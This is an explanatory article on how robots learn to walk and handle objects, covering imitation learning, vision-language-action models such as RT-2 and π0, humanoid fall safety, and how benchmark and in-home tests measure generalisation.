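One likely reason is that the ground is easier to simulate than most objects. A foot touches a hard floor at a few points, and the simulator only has to calculate how hard the foot presses at each point and whether it slips.

ANYmal's ability to walk through mud counts against this explanation. Lee and colleagues trained the robot only on rigid ground, because simulators could not reproduce mud or snow well, but it walked through both. In mud it averaged 0.34 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for the older controller. Walking's tolerance for error seems to matter more. A gripper that closes 3 cm from the handle of a cup misses it, but a foot that sinks 3 cm too far can still push the body forward, and the next step comes less than half a second later.

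Stepping stones remove most of this tolerance. The G1's foot is 21 cm long and the stones in Zhang and colleagues' course were 25 cm across, which leaves 2 cm at each end. Two of the robot's four failures came from landing near the edge of a stone.

Success at walking is also easy to score. The simulator tracks the robot's speed and tilt at every moment, so the policy gets useful feedback long before it can walk well. Folding a shirt is harder to score because somebody first has to define "folded". Walking is somewhat harder to score on stairs, since a robot that treads on the edge of each stair can get a perfect score for speed until it slips. Zhang and colleagues added penalties for landing on an edge or with part of the sole unsupported. A computer can calculate these penalties from the shape of the stairs, so walking on stairs is still relatively easy to score.

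Finally, a walking robot has few kinds of object to deal with. The same 108 height measurements can describe a slope, a staircase or a pile of blocks. But walking takes on some of the difficulty of manipulation when the robot's balance depends on how a separate object moves. Lee and colleagues fixed 10 kg to ANYmal, almost a quarter of its weight, and it still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, although they had never simulated a load. The G1 carried only 2 kg, but the load hung from a hook, and in one run it swung and made the robot fall. Training had included vertical forces on the hands, but a swinging load also pulls sideways.

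### Is it safe to stand next to one?

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that full-size walking humanoids are not safe for people to be near. Brooks is a roboticist who has built humanoids since 1992, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has both long experience and a commercial interest. (His essay is mainly about touch and dexterity, which a later section covers.)

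People store energy in springy tendons as they walk, but today's humanoids are stiff. When a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put in a large amount of energy to recover. If the recovery works, the legs get rid of that energy against the ground over the next few steps. If it fails, the robot falls with its heavy metal limbs moving fast.

Visitors who have stood next to a half-size humanoid may underestimate the danger of a full-size one. Brooks points out that mass grows with the cube of size, so a robot 1.5 times as large in every direction has about 3.4 times the mass (1.5³) and needs that much more energy to move in the same way. A robot twice as large has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it is walking.

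Brooks's figure of eight times the energy is right for limbs that move at the same speed, but too low for a fall. A robot scaled up to twice the height has eight times the mass and also falls twice as far, so the energy is 16 times as large. Makers don't have to enlarge every part in proportion, though, and a slimmer or lighter robot would do less damage. Brooks also thinks that most companies still build on the zero-moment point, with reinforcement learning added on top. In *STEP* and *RPL*, a neural network sends joint targets directly instead, but the robots have similarly stiff, motor-driven bodies, so his concern applies to them too.

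A reader of the essay suggested that a robot could cut power to its motors when it senses a fall, and that makers could use carbon fibre and padding. Brooks answered that the limbs are already moving fast by then, "like an axe falling on you", and that the rest of the machine still comes down. Lighter materials and padding seem more promising because they reduce the harm from a fall.

Another commenter, who appears to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, wrote that safety standards for industrial robots need to expand to include humanoids and that this work is under way. In the meantime, a factory can keep the robot in a workcell, a separate area that people don't enter while the robot is running, as factories already do with other robots. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave the workcell. Brooks was sceptical.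 He noted that even wheeled robots, which don't topple when they lose power, struggle to get safety approval.

A workcell protects people, but it weakens the case for a human-shaped robot. Brooks asks why a factory wouldn't install a machine designed for the job if no people share the space.

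## How do robots learn to handle objects?

Robots learn to handle objects mainly by copying people, a method called imitation learning. A person teleoperates the robot through a task while software records the camera images, joint readings and commanded movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images and readings. Trial and error in simulation, which works well for walking, plays a smaller part.

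### Recording the examples

In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded a humanoid loading a dishwasher and wiping a whiteboard while an operator steered it with a virtual-reality controller. The robot's hand follows the controller while the operator holds down the trigger. When the operator lets go, the arm stays where it is, so the operator can move their own hand back to a comfortable position. Another button closes the robot's four fingers together. New users typically needed less than ten minutes of practice.

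Leader-and-follower arms are a common alternative. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed system, built for under $20,000, for fine work such as slotting in a battery or threading a cable tie.

Each recording is a long list of pairs. One half of the pair is an observation *o*, meaning the images and joint readings at that moment, and the other is the movement *a* that the person made. The simplest training method adjusts the policy π to make this error as small as possible on average:

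(π(*o*) − *a*)²

Training a robot to copy people by minimizing its average error works badly when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a jug stands between the gripper and a cup, and half the operators reach around it on the left and half on the right. The single path with the smallest average error is halfway between the two, which sends the gripper straight into the jug.

### How small errors add up

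Recordings of skilled demonstrations seldom show how to get back on course, because a good operator rarely lets the gripper drift 3 cm off it. If the robot drifts that far, its camera image no longer resembles the training images, so its next movement is likely to be worse and it drifts further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical limit on the expected number of mistakes a robot makes when it learns from demonstrations. If a policy picks a wrong movement with probability *ε* in the situations that the demonstrations cover, the chance of at least one mistake over a task of *T* steps is at most *εT*. After the first mistake, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, for a total of at most *T* mistakes. The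 expected number of mistakes is therefore at most *εT* × *T*, or *εT*².

The remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to have the expert correct the robot's own attempts. The robot runs its policy, and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. These answers join the training data, the policy trains again on all of it, and the process repeats. The expected total falls to about *uεT*, where *u* is the most that one wrong movement can add to that total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake immediately, *u* is 1.

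For a policy that makes one mistake in a thousand steps (*ε* = 0.001), the limits are:

| Steps in the task | With correction, *εT* | Without correction, *εT*² | Exact number in one bad case without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 |

The last column comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a difficult problem, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous answer. The program's mistakes total about half the limit, but that total still grows about 86-fold when the task becomes ten times longer.

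These are bounds, and a real robot may do much better. Even in the 100-step task, at least 90% of attempts contain no mistakes, and the average is high only because a few attempts could go completely wrong. The advantage of correction disappears when the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as a dropped egg, because *u* can then be as large as *T*.

ANYmal's student policy learned in much the same way, but its teacher was software that could provide corrections at every moment. Here, a person has to watch the robot's attempts and correct them.

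More recent theory makes plain imitation look worse. Ross and colleagues counted each movement as right or wrong, but a joint angle is nearly always slightly off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step makes the existing error 10% larger, a gripper that starts 1 mm off will be about 12 cm off after 50 steps.

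They also prove that two measures that take fairly little effort can prevent this. One is to predict several movements at once and carry them out without looking again, which works if the robot's low-level controllers already keep it steady. The other is to add small random jolts while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries. Neither requires the expert to correct the robot's attempts afterwards, though the second assumes the expert can recover from the jolts.

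### RT-2: robot movements as text

In July 2023, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which established the approach most later systems build on. Its researchers started with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) and trained it to output robot movements as if they were words. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

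*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes one cycle. The robot's camera takes a picture of a counter with a can of Coca-Cola and framed photos of three celebrities. Google's software sends the picture to the model with the question "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?" The model returns a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".

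Apart from the first, each number picks one of 256 equal slices of a range. Lee calls the next three numbers coordinates, but Brohan and colleagues define them as changes from the gripper's present position. If the ranges were 10 cm and 30 degrees in either direction (figures chosen here for illustration), the string would decode like this:

| Number | What it sets | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
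| 1 | Whether to end the task | Presumably "carry on" |
| 128 | Shift along the first axis | 0 cm |
| 91 | Shift along the second axis | −2.9 cm |
| 241 | Shift along the third axis | +8.9 cm |
| 5 | Turn about the first axis | −29° |
| 101 | Turn about the second axis | −6° |
| 127 | Turn about the third axis | 0° |
| 217 | Gripper opening | 85% of its range |

The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives the same question again. Moving the can may take dozens of these cycles. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, far too many for a computer on board the robot, so it ran in a data centre at only one to three cycles a second.

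The robot examples came from an earlier project, *RT-1*, for which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) spent 17 months collecting over 130,000 human demonstrations with 13 robots in office kitchens, or roughly 590 a month for each robot. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. All of them ended in success, so they may include few of the awkward situations a robot gets into when it drifts off course.

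During training, the researchers mixed these examples with the web images and text that the vision-language model had first learned from. They found this worked better than training on robot data alone. The robot moved the can to the photo of Taylor Swift, even though no robot example had involved her. It could also pick out a rock as an improvised hammer.

The web data helped RT-2 choose what to move and where, but Brohan and colleagues write that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. It could apply "pick up" to an object that wasn't in the demonstrations, but it could not learn to fold a shirt from web pages about folding shirts.

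### Several movements at a time

A robot can push a can across a counter by making two or three decisions a second, but folding cloth requires more. Later models therefore use each image to predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. π0, the first model from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts chunks of 50 movements, each lasting one second at a rate of 50 movements a second.

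However, the robot doesn't respond to new images while carrying out a chunk. If someone knocks the cup during that second, the gripper keeps moving toward where the cup was. Many systems reduce the delay by carrying out only the first part of each chunk and then predicting a new one.

Robots succeed much more often when they choose movements in chunks, or short sequences, than when they choose them one at a time. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Policies that chose one movement at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for policies that used chunks. In a harder simulated task, hanging up a tool, chunks raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

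Lazzati and colleagues also tried a policy that still made a decision at every step, but used an image from several steps earlier. It succeeded in 94% of attempts on the same 90 tasks, so the main explanation can't be that a robot making fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

Old images help partly because people pause. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure they had a grip. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the latest image can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, and it sometimes moves too early. An image from before the pause doesn't have this ambiguity. Older images also predate the latest errors, so they tend to look more like the training data.

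Delay explained only part of the gain, because the delayed policy reached just 52% on the tool-hanging task. The researchers attribute the rest to an effect like averaging several forecasts. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict each movement from images taken at many different times beforehand, and the errors in these predictions partly cancel out.

### From random noise to a smooth movement

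π0 also generates movements differently from RT-2. Instead of producing numbers one after another like words, it starts with a chunk of random numbers and gradually turns it into a chunk of movements. This technique is called flow matching, and it is closely related to the diffusion method used in image generators.

Take a single joint that the demonstrator moved to 40 degrees. In training, the software draws a random number, say 10, and mixes it with the recorded one. A quarter of the way from the first to the second, the mixture is 17.5. The network receives 17.5, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction from the random number to the recorded one, which is 40 − 10 = 30. When the robot is working, there is no recorded number. The software draws a new random *x* and repeats this step ten times:

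*x* ← *x* + 0.1 *v*

where *v* is the network's output. If *x* starts at 10 and *v* stays at 30, each step adds 3 degrees and *x* ends at 40. The real model does this for every joint and all 50 movements at once.

In principle, flow matching solves the problem of the jug. If −20 means passing it on the left and +20 means passing it on the right, ordinary training produces the average, 0, and the gripper hits the jug. With flow matching, a random start slightly to the left leads to −20 and one slightly to the right leads to +20, so the gripper passes on one side or the other.

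It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Lazzati and colleagues found that their diffusion policies rarely produced clearly different movements for the same image, and they cite earlier work with the same finding. The repeated steps also take time. Qi and colleagues instead used a network that output several movements at once and scored them, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. In training, they adjusted only the output closest to the human's movement, so different outputs could specialise in different ways of doing the task. Their method did better than both a diffusion policy and ordinary imitation on the dishwasher and whiteboard tasks.

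### Many robot bodies and a slow planner

In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) combined a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with a network of 300 million, the "action expert", which does the flow matching. They trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, covering 68 tasks and seven arrangements of arms and bases, and also on a public collection from 22 kinds of robot.

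Robots with different bodies need different amounts of data to describe a movement. A robot with one arm needs fewer numbers than one with two arms on wheels. To train one network on all of its robots, Physical Intelligence uses a list long enough for the most complex robot and fills the unused places with zeros for the others.

Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages, partly to deal with compounding errors. They first used a large, varied collection of data that includes mistakes and recoveries, then a smaller set of polished demonstrations of the target task. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them would not learn to correct its own. Training on the mixed collection alone would leave the model slow and clumsy.

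The next model, π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), added a planner so that a robot could tidy a whole kitchen, a job of 10 to 15 minutes. At 50 movements a second, that is at least 30,000 movements, too many to treat sensibly as one sequence. When π0.5 receives an instruction such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", then generates a chunk of movements for that subtask. The same network does both, but it chooses a new subtask less often than a new chunk.

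The two steps can learn from different data. A static arm in a laboratory can supply examples of picking up a plate, even if it has never been used in a kitchen. Web images can help the planner recognise a drying rack. Some of the planner's examples came from people who told a trained robot aloud which subtask to do next, while the robot controlled its own movements.

Only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first training stage came from mobile robots doing housework, about 400 hours in about 100 homes. To find out whether the other data helped, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model without some of it and tested each version ten times on each of four household tasks. Leaving out the data from other robots made the results significantly worse. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to these tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of object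 that were missing from its robot data.

### Learning from the robot's own practice

A policy that only imitates has little chance of becoming faster or more reliable than the people it copies. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, which also learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call the method RECAP. After an initial round of training on demonstrations, it works as follows:

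1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by teleoperation when something is going wrong, then hands back control.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain before the task is complete. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The software uses these estimates to judge each stretch of movement. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps, and ten steps later it has fallen to 80. The robot has gained 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, which is better than expected. If it has fumbled and the estimate has risen to 130, it has lost ground.
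4. The policy trains again on all the data, with an extra line of text beside each movement. The line is "Advantage: positive" if the movement scored above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The operator's corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot goes back to work, the software gives it the "positive" line every time, so the policy produces the kind of movement that went with that label.

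The labels let the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. They also mark good movements in attempts that later failed. Operators' corrections alone could not do all of this. Amin and colleagues note that people's interventions vary in quality and do little to improve details such as speed.

The tasks were realistic and long. To make a double espresso, the robot had to grind the beans, press down the grounds, lock the filter holder into a professional machine, bring a cup and serve the drink within 200 seconds. The laundry task involved folding 11 kinds of item, though the researchers measured performance only on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest. The robot also assembled cardboard boxes of a kind used in a factory.

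In the espresso and varied laundry tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the gain on espresso must have come from speed. The final success rate was above 90%, so the rate before practice was probably around 80%, and that improvement alone would raise output by only about an eighth.

The other tasks each took hundreds of practice attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised output by 50%. For boxes, each round took 600 attempts by the robot alone and another 360 with an operator ready to step in. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a separate test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt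 correctly 97% of the time.

π\*0.6 also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. It is still far from teaching itself, however. People labelled the attempts, corrected some of them and put everything back in place for the next one. The robot also explored very little. It mostly repeated small variations of what it could already do, so the method depends on demonstrations that are good enough to start from.

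### Predicting video before acting

A VLA turns the current camera image directly into a movement. A newer kind of model also predicts what the camera will show next. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the term world-action model for a policy that starts from a model of how scenes change, often one trained on video, and learns to output the matching movements.

*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, LingBot-VA 2.0. About twice a second, a planner writes an instruction such as "Pick up the red bottle on the table." The main model compresses recent camera images into a compact code and predicts the code for the next moment, when the gripper should be closer to the bottle. Another part of the network compares the present with this prediction and outputs the movements that would lead from one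 to the other.

While the robot carries out those movements, the model predicts what comes after them. This saves time but brings back compounding errors, because each prediction would be based on an earlier one. LingBot-VA 2.0 therefore corrects its predictions with every new camera image. At its fastest, it can send the robot 225 movements a second.

This approach is attractive mainly because there is so much video in the world. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company trained its Cosmos 3 model on 348 million videos of real-world motion but only eight million samples of actions. A video of someone opening a jar shows how lids turn, though it contains no joint angles for a robot to copy.

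Zhang, Li and colleagues extract a substitute for the missing angles. One network compresses the change between two successive moments of a video into a very short code, and a second network reconstructs the later moment from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is too short to hold the whole picture, it has to capture what moved and how. The main model then trains on ordinary video, using these codes in place of actions.

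Successive moments also look so alike that a model can score well by predicting that nothing will change. To discourage this, the researchers made the model predict several stretches of the future at once. They report that the system can learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and beats π0.5 by a wide margin in simulation and on real robots.

Other companies are taking the same route. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a policy for its NEO humanoid that generates a video from a written instruction and then derives the robot's movements from the video. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* announces a model, built on the video training behind Runway's other models, that anyone can download and adapt to their own robot.

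It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from predicting video. *Pretrained to Imagine* and similar accounts compare whole systems. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, points out that these systems often differ in their video model, training signals and way of producing movements all at once, so a model that beats π0.5 might owe its lead to any of these. The project provides a common framework, trained on over 10,000 hours of robot video, in which researchers can change one part while keeping the others fixed.

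## How reliable are learned skills in new places and with new objects?

The best learned policies now succeed more than nine times in ten at jobs they have practised. In the strongest test of 2026 in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects, robots succeeded a little more than half the time. Robots still fail at most jobs that nobody has demonstrated to them, with some striking exceptions.

Generalisation is the ability to cope with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. When Black and colleagues introduced π0.5 in April 2025, they called it the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Every home has different things in different places, so a household robot would not be a practical product if an engineer had to retrain it for each customer.

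### What ten good trials are worth

Suppose a robot folds ten shirts out of ten. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect run is *p*^10. For a robot that succeeds only 74% of the time, this comes to 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with a true rate as low as 74%. Longer perfect runs rule out more:

| Trials, all successful | Lowest true rate still compatible |
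|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The E1 humanoid's 20 successful climbs of 20 cm stairs, for example, show only that it probably manages at least 86% of such climbs.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the robot will face the same conditions later. A buyer can learn very little about other shirts and tables from ten trials with one shirt on one table, and a thousand such trials would hardly help.

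Robots now do well on tasks they have practised. Success rates like those of π\*0.6 at making espresso and folding T-shirts are high enough for jobs where mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoids were working in them "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5 and put toys away, folded towels and made a bed.

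Figure had trained the robots to do these chores, but in other places. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary from a Korean software community, explains how the company kept the test separate from the training. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, then used an AI model, followed by human reviewers, to check that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had. Each chore had its own policy, which stayed the same in every home.

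Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or spread the duvet and place its two upper corners and both pillows at the head of the bed. It had a minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. There was no partial credit, and Figure kept its rule that a safety intervention counts as a failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the scorers did not know which policy they were watching.

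Figure compared two policies that had the same design and the same examples of the chores. One started from random settings and learned only from those examples. The other first trained on Index, which Figure's *Introducing Index* describes as a large collection of human behaviour that the company gathers from people through an app.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
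| Putting toys away | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives 9% for the lower total, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

This is much better evidence than a film. With 420 trials, chance alone would leave the true rate between about 52% and 61%, but the real uncertainty is wider because trials in the same home are affected by the same difficulties. Adcock also posted four hours of footage, but that allows only 34 seconds per trial, so it can't show all 420 at normal speed, and the counts matter more than the footage.

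Figure's claim that the robot succeeded at least once in every home is weak evidence of reliability. There were 14 trials per home on average, so a robot that succeeds 56% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in each. The claim does suggest that no home was impossible for the robot.

The comparison with 8% shows only that training on Index is far better than no earlier training, and few developers would start from nothing. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model, as RT-2 and π0 did. To find out whether recordings of human behaviour are better than the alternatives, Figure would need to train a policy built on such a model with the same examples and test it in the same 30 homes.

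A more practical comparison is with Helix 02, which needed examples recorded in the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as many examples of the task, and did so across 30 unfamiliar homes rather than in one familiar home. If this result holds up, Figure could sell a robot without first recording demonstrations of the task in the buyer's home.

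爱范儿 is disappointed that there were only three chores, and suggests that 10 to 12 chores at 80–90% would bring home use within reach. It also doubts that rented homes contain all the mess of family life, such as Lego on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa. Figure's testers did make a mess by scattering toys, crumpling towels and pulling the bedding about, but they chose which items to scatter.

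极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's peers say the system can't generalise at all. This seems inconsistent with 237 complete successes in unfamiliar homes. The claim would fairly describe the test if "generalise" meant doing a chore the robot had never been taught, because Figure didn't try that. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service, reports that Figure does not consider the problem of a general-purpose humanoid solved.

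### Why long jobs fail so often

Toys had the lowest success rate of the three chores, although picking up a toy is probably easier than folding a towel. The likely reason is the number of toys. If a job has ten steps, each step works 95% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the robot finishes

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or 60% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

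The same arithmetic, run backwards, converts Figure's results into success rates per item. If each toy is an independent step, a 40% success rate with 14 toys means the robot put away about 94% of individual toys. The policy without Index would have put away about 81%. For towels, the rates would be about 89% and 54%. These are rough estimates, since one awkward toy under a sofa can spoil an otherwise easy trial. But they suggest that Figure's all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look worse than it would to someone who just wants fewer toys on the floor, and makes the benefit of Index look larger. That scoring is still the right choice for a robot meant to work while its owner is out.

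Earlier in 2026, Figure filmed a humanoid running Helix 02 as it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in a row over four minutes. If each action succeeded 95% of the time, a robot would complete all 61 about 4% of the time. To complete them half the time, it would need a success rate of about 98.9% per action. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts.

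Retrying makes a robot much more likely to finish a long job. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish only 11% of jobs if it has one try at each step. If it notices its failures and can try each step twice, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it finishes 66% of jobs. When a grasp or fold goes wrong, Helix 2.5 may back away, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed to try again. Its 56% success rate should already include any retries it managed within the time limits, although 爱范儿 treats this ability as a reason not to worry too much about the 44% of trials that failed.

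A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again, but not if it drops a glass and breaks it. Figure's three chores involve soft or sturdy things, so they suit a robot that recovers from its errors.

### Clean scenes and cluttered scenes

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time and repeat a test thousands of times, which would be impractical in rented homes. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, has a clean version of each task and a randomised version that varies features such as clutter, lighting and background. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares models under two training schemes. In one, a model trains on 50 demonstrations of each task, all in clean scenes. The other adds 500 demonstrations per task in randomised scenes.

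| Model | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, randomised test | Mixed training, clean test | Mixed training, randomised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| OpenWAM-α | 89.4% | 48.7% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| CogACT2 | 90.4% | 74.0% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

When trained only on clean scenes, π0.5 scores 25 percentage points lower in randomised scenes than in clean ones. Fast-WAM, trained the same way, does slightly better than π0.5 in clean scenes but fails almost completely in randomised ones. After training on both kinds of scene, Fast-WAM performs equally well in each.

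The mixed-training scores often look the most impressive, but they measure something easier. A model that has seen 500 examples of the task with varied clutter is already familiar with cluttered tables. It has learned to handle the kinds of variation its developers thought to include. That is valuable in a warehouse where the developers know roughly what will vary, but the scores don't measure how the robot will respond when something else changes.

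Mixed training also uses 11 times as many demonstrations, which must account for some of the improvement. Scores in clean scenes rise too, by nearly ten points for π0.5.

A model can avoid a large drop even after clean training. GigaBrain-0.7-Base, one of the models compared, scores about 67% in both kinds of scene. π0.5 and CogACT2 probably hold up better than Fast-WAM partly because they had a lot of earlier training on robot data, while Fast-WAM had none. Liang and colleagues took some of the scores for rival models from the rivals' own reports, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

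Success rates vary even more with the benchmark than with the scene. In the same comparison, π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO. It falls to 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as different lighting and camera positions, and to 58.6% on LIBERO-PRO, the version in which grippers closed on empty air. On RoboDojo, a much harder set of simulated tasks, it succeeds 6.9% of the time.

Liang and colleagues list VPP2 as the leading model on RoboDojo, with a success rate of 32.3%, followed by their own CogACT2 at 26.5% and InternW0-Δ at 23.9%. Progress has been fast, since VPP2 succeeds nearly five times as often as π0.5, but it still fails in about two attempts out of three. Its score is only 39.3 on a second measure that gives partial credit, so many of its failures must come early in the task.

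### The same model with a different score

A model's score can also change a great deal when the benchmark stays the same. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) studied ten LIBERO tasks in which a robot picks up a named object and puts it in a basket. In six of them, the object sits in exactly the same place in all 50 official starting layouts. The researchers moved it 4 to 12 cm. To make sure the new positions were reasonable, they kept only those where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time.

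X-VLA and π0.5 performed almost equally well with the official layouts, succeeding in 97.8% and 98.2% of attempts, but when the object was moved, X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 only to 89.5%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded on every layout before a shift of 8 cm and failed on all of them afterwards. Choosing positions that suit one model could have favoured others like it, so the researchers repeated the selection with different models, and the main result held.

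π0.5 needed the right setting to do so well. Its standard configuration carries out a chunk of 50 movements, lasting two and a half seconds, before looking again. With that setting, it succeeded in only 40.2% of attempts with the object moved. When it looked again after every ten movements, its success rate more than doubled without any retraining. X-VLA gained nothing from the same change. Nor is looking more often always better. In another simulator, every configuration that Ide and colleagues tried did worst when it carried out the fewest movements between looks.

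The wording of the instruction can also affect scores. The software behind LIBERO-Plus adds technical labels to about 85% of its instructions, so an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket may end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing the labels raised the score of one small model, SmolVLA-LP, from 7.3% to 59.0% on the object tasks. Without that comparison, the low score could have been mistaken for an effect of lighting or camera angle. Scores for eight of the ten models changed by at most 8.2 points, so the labels distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

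Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone buying a robot is that extra training on a task can make it less reliable when objects are moved. Ide and colleagues tuned π0.5 further on individual tasks. On one task, it kept a perfect score on the official layouts, but its success with the object moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success at the moved positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method. A company that tunes a robot for one workstation could easily cause a similar drop without noticing, because the robot would pass every test there as long as the parts tray stayed in place.

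Real rooms usually change in several ways at once. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with combinations of disturbances. The models' average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three. No model led in all three combinations tested. A developer who tests lighting and table height separately may therefore overestimate how well a model will perform in a dim room with a low table.

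### Jobs that nobody demonstrated

A task that was missing from the training data is harder for a robot than a task it was trained on, such as folding a towel, even when the towel and the house are unfamiliar. Developers have also shown less success with new tasks.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded laundry with a robot arm for which it had no folding examples. It had learned about folding from other robots and had to apply the movements to an arm with a different shape and reach. This is a new combination of a known task and a known machine, so it falls somewhere between coping with variation and doing something wholly new. It could still save a lot of work, because a company that builds a new arm would not have to record every skill again.

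π0.7 also follows instructions for jobs with several stages that involve kitchen appliances in unfamiliar kitchens, including an air fryer. Its training examples came with more than the name of the task. They included detailed descriptions of how to do it, pictures of what the scene should look like partway through, and notes about the recording. A user can give the same kinds of guidance when the robot is working. A robot that has pulled out many drawers and put down many objects already has most of the movements needed to load an air fryer, and detailed instructions can tell it how to put them together. But whoever writes those instructions is doing some of the robot's thinking.

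Demonstrations like these show that a model can combine old skills in a new way, but they are a poor guide to how often it will, because developers naturally choose new tasks that work. Results are much weaker on benchmarks, where the tasks are fixed before anyone knows which ones a model can do.

Liang and colleagues built one such test by keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction. CogACT2 had the best average of the nine models, at 61.2%. It chose the right action every time and usually found the right object, but when the instruction specified a stacking order, it succeeded in only 10.8% of attempts. The best score on that part was 14.2%. Several of the models had scored around 90% or more on the ordinary version of the benchmark, so they could stack objects but had trouble doing it in the order requested.

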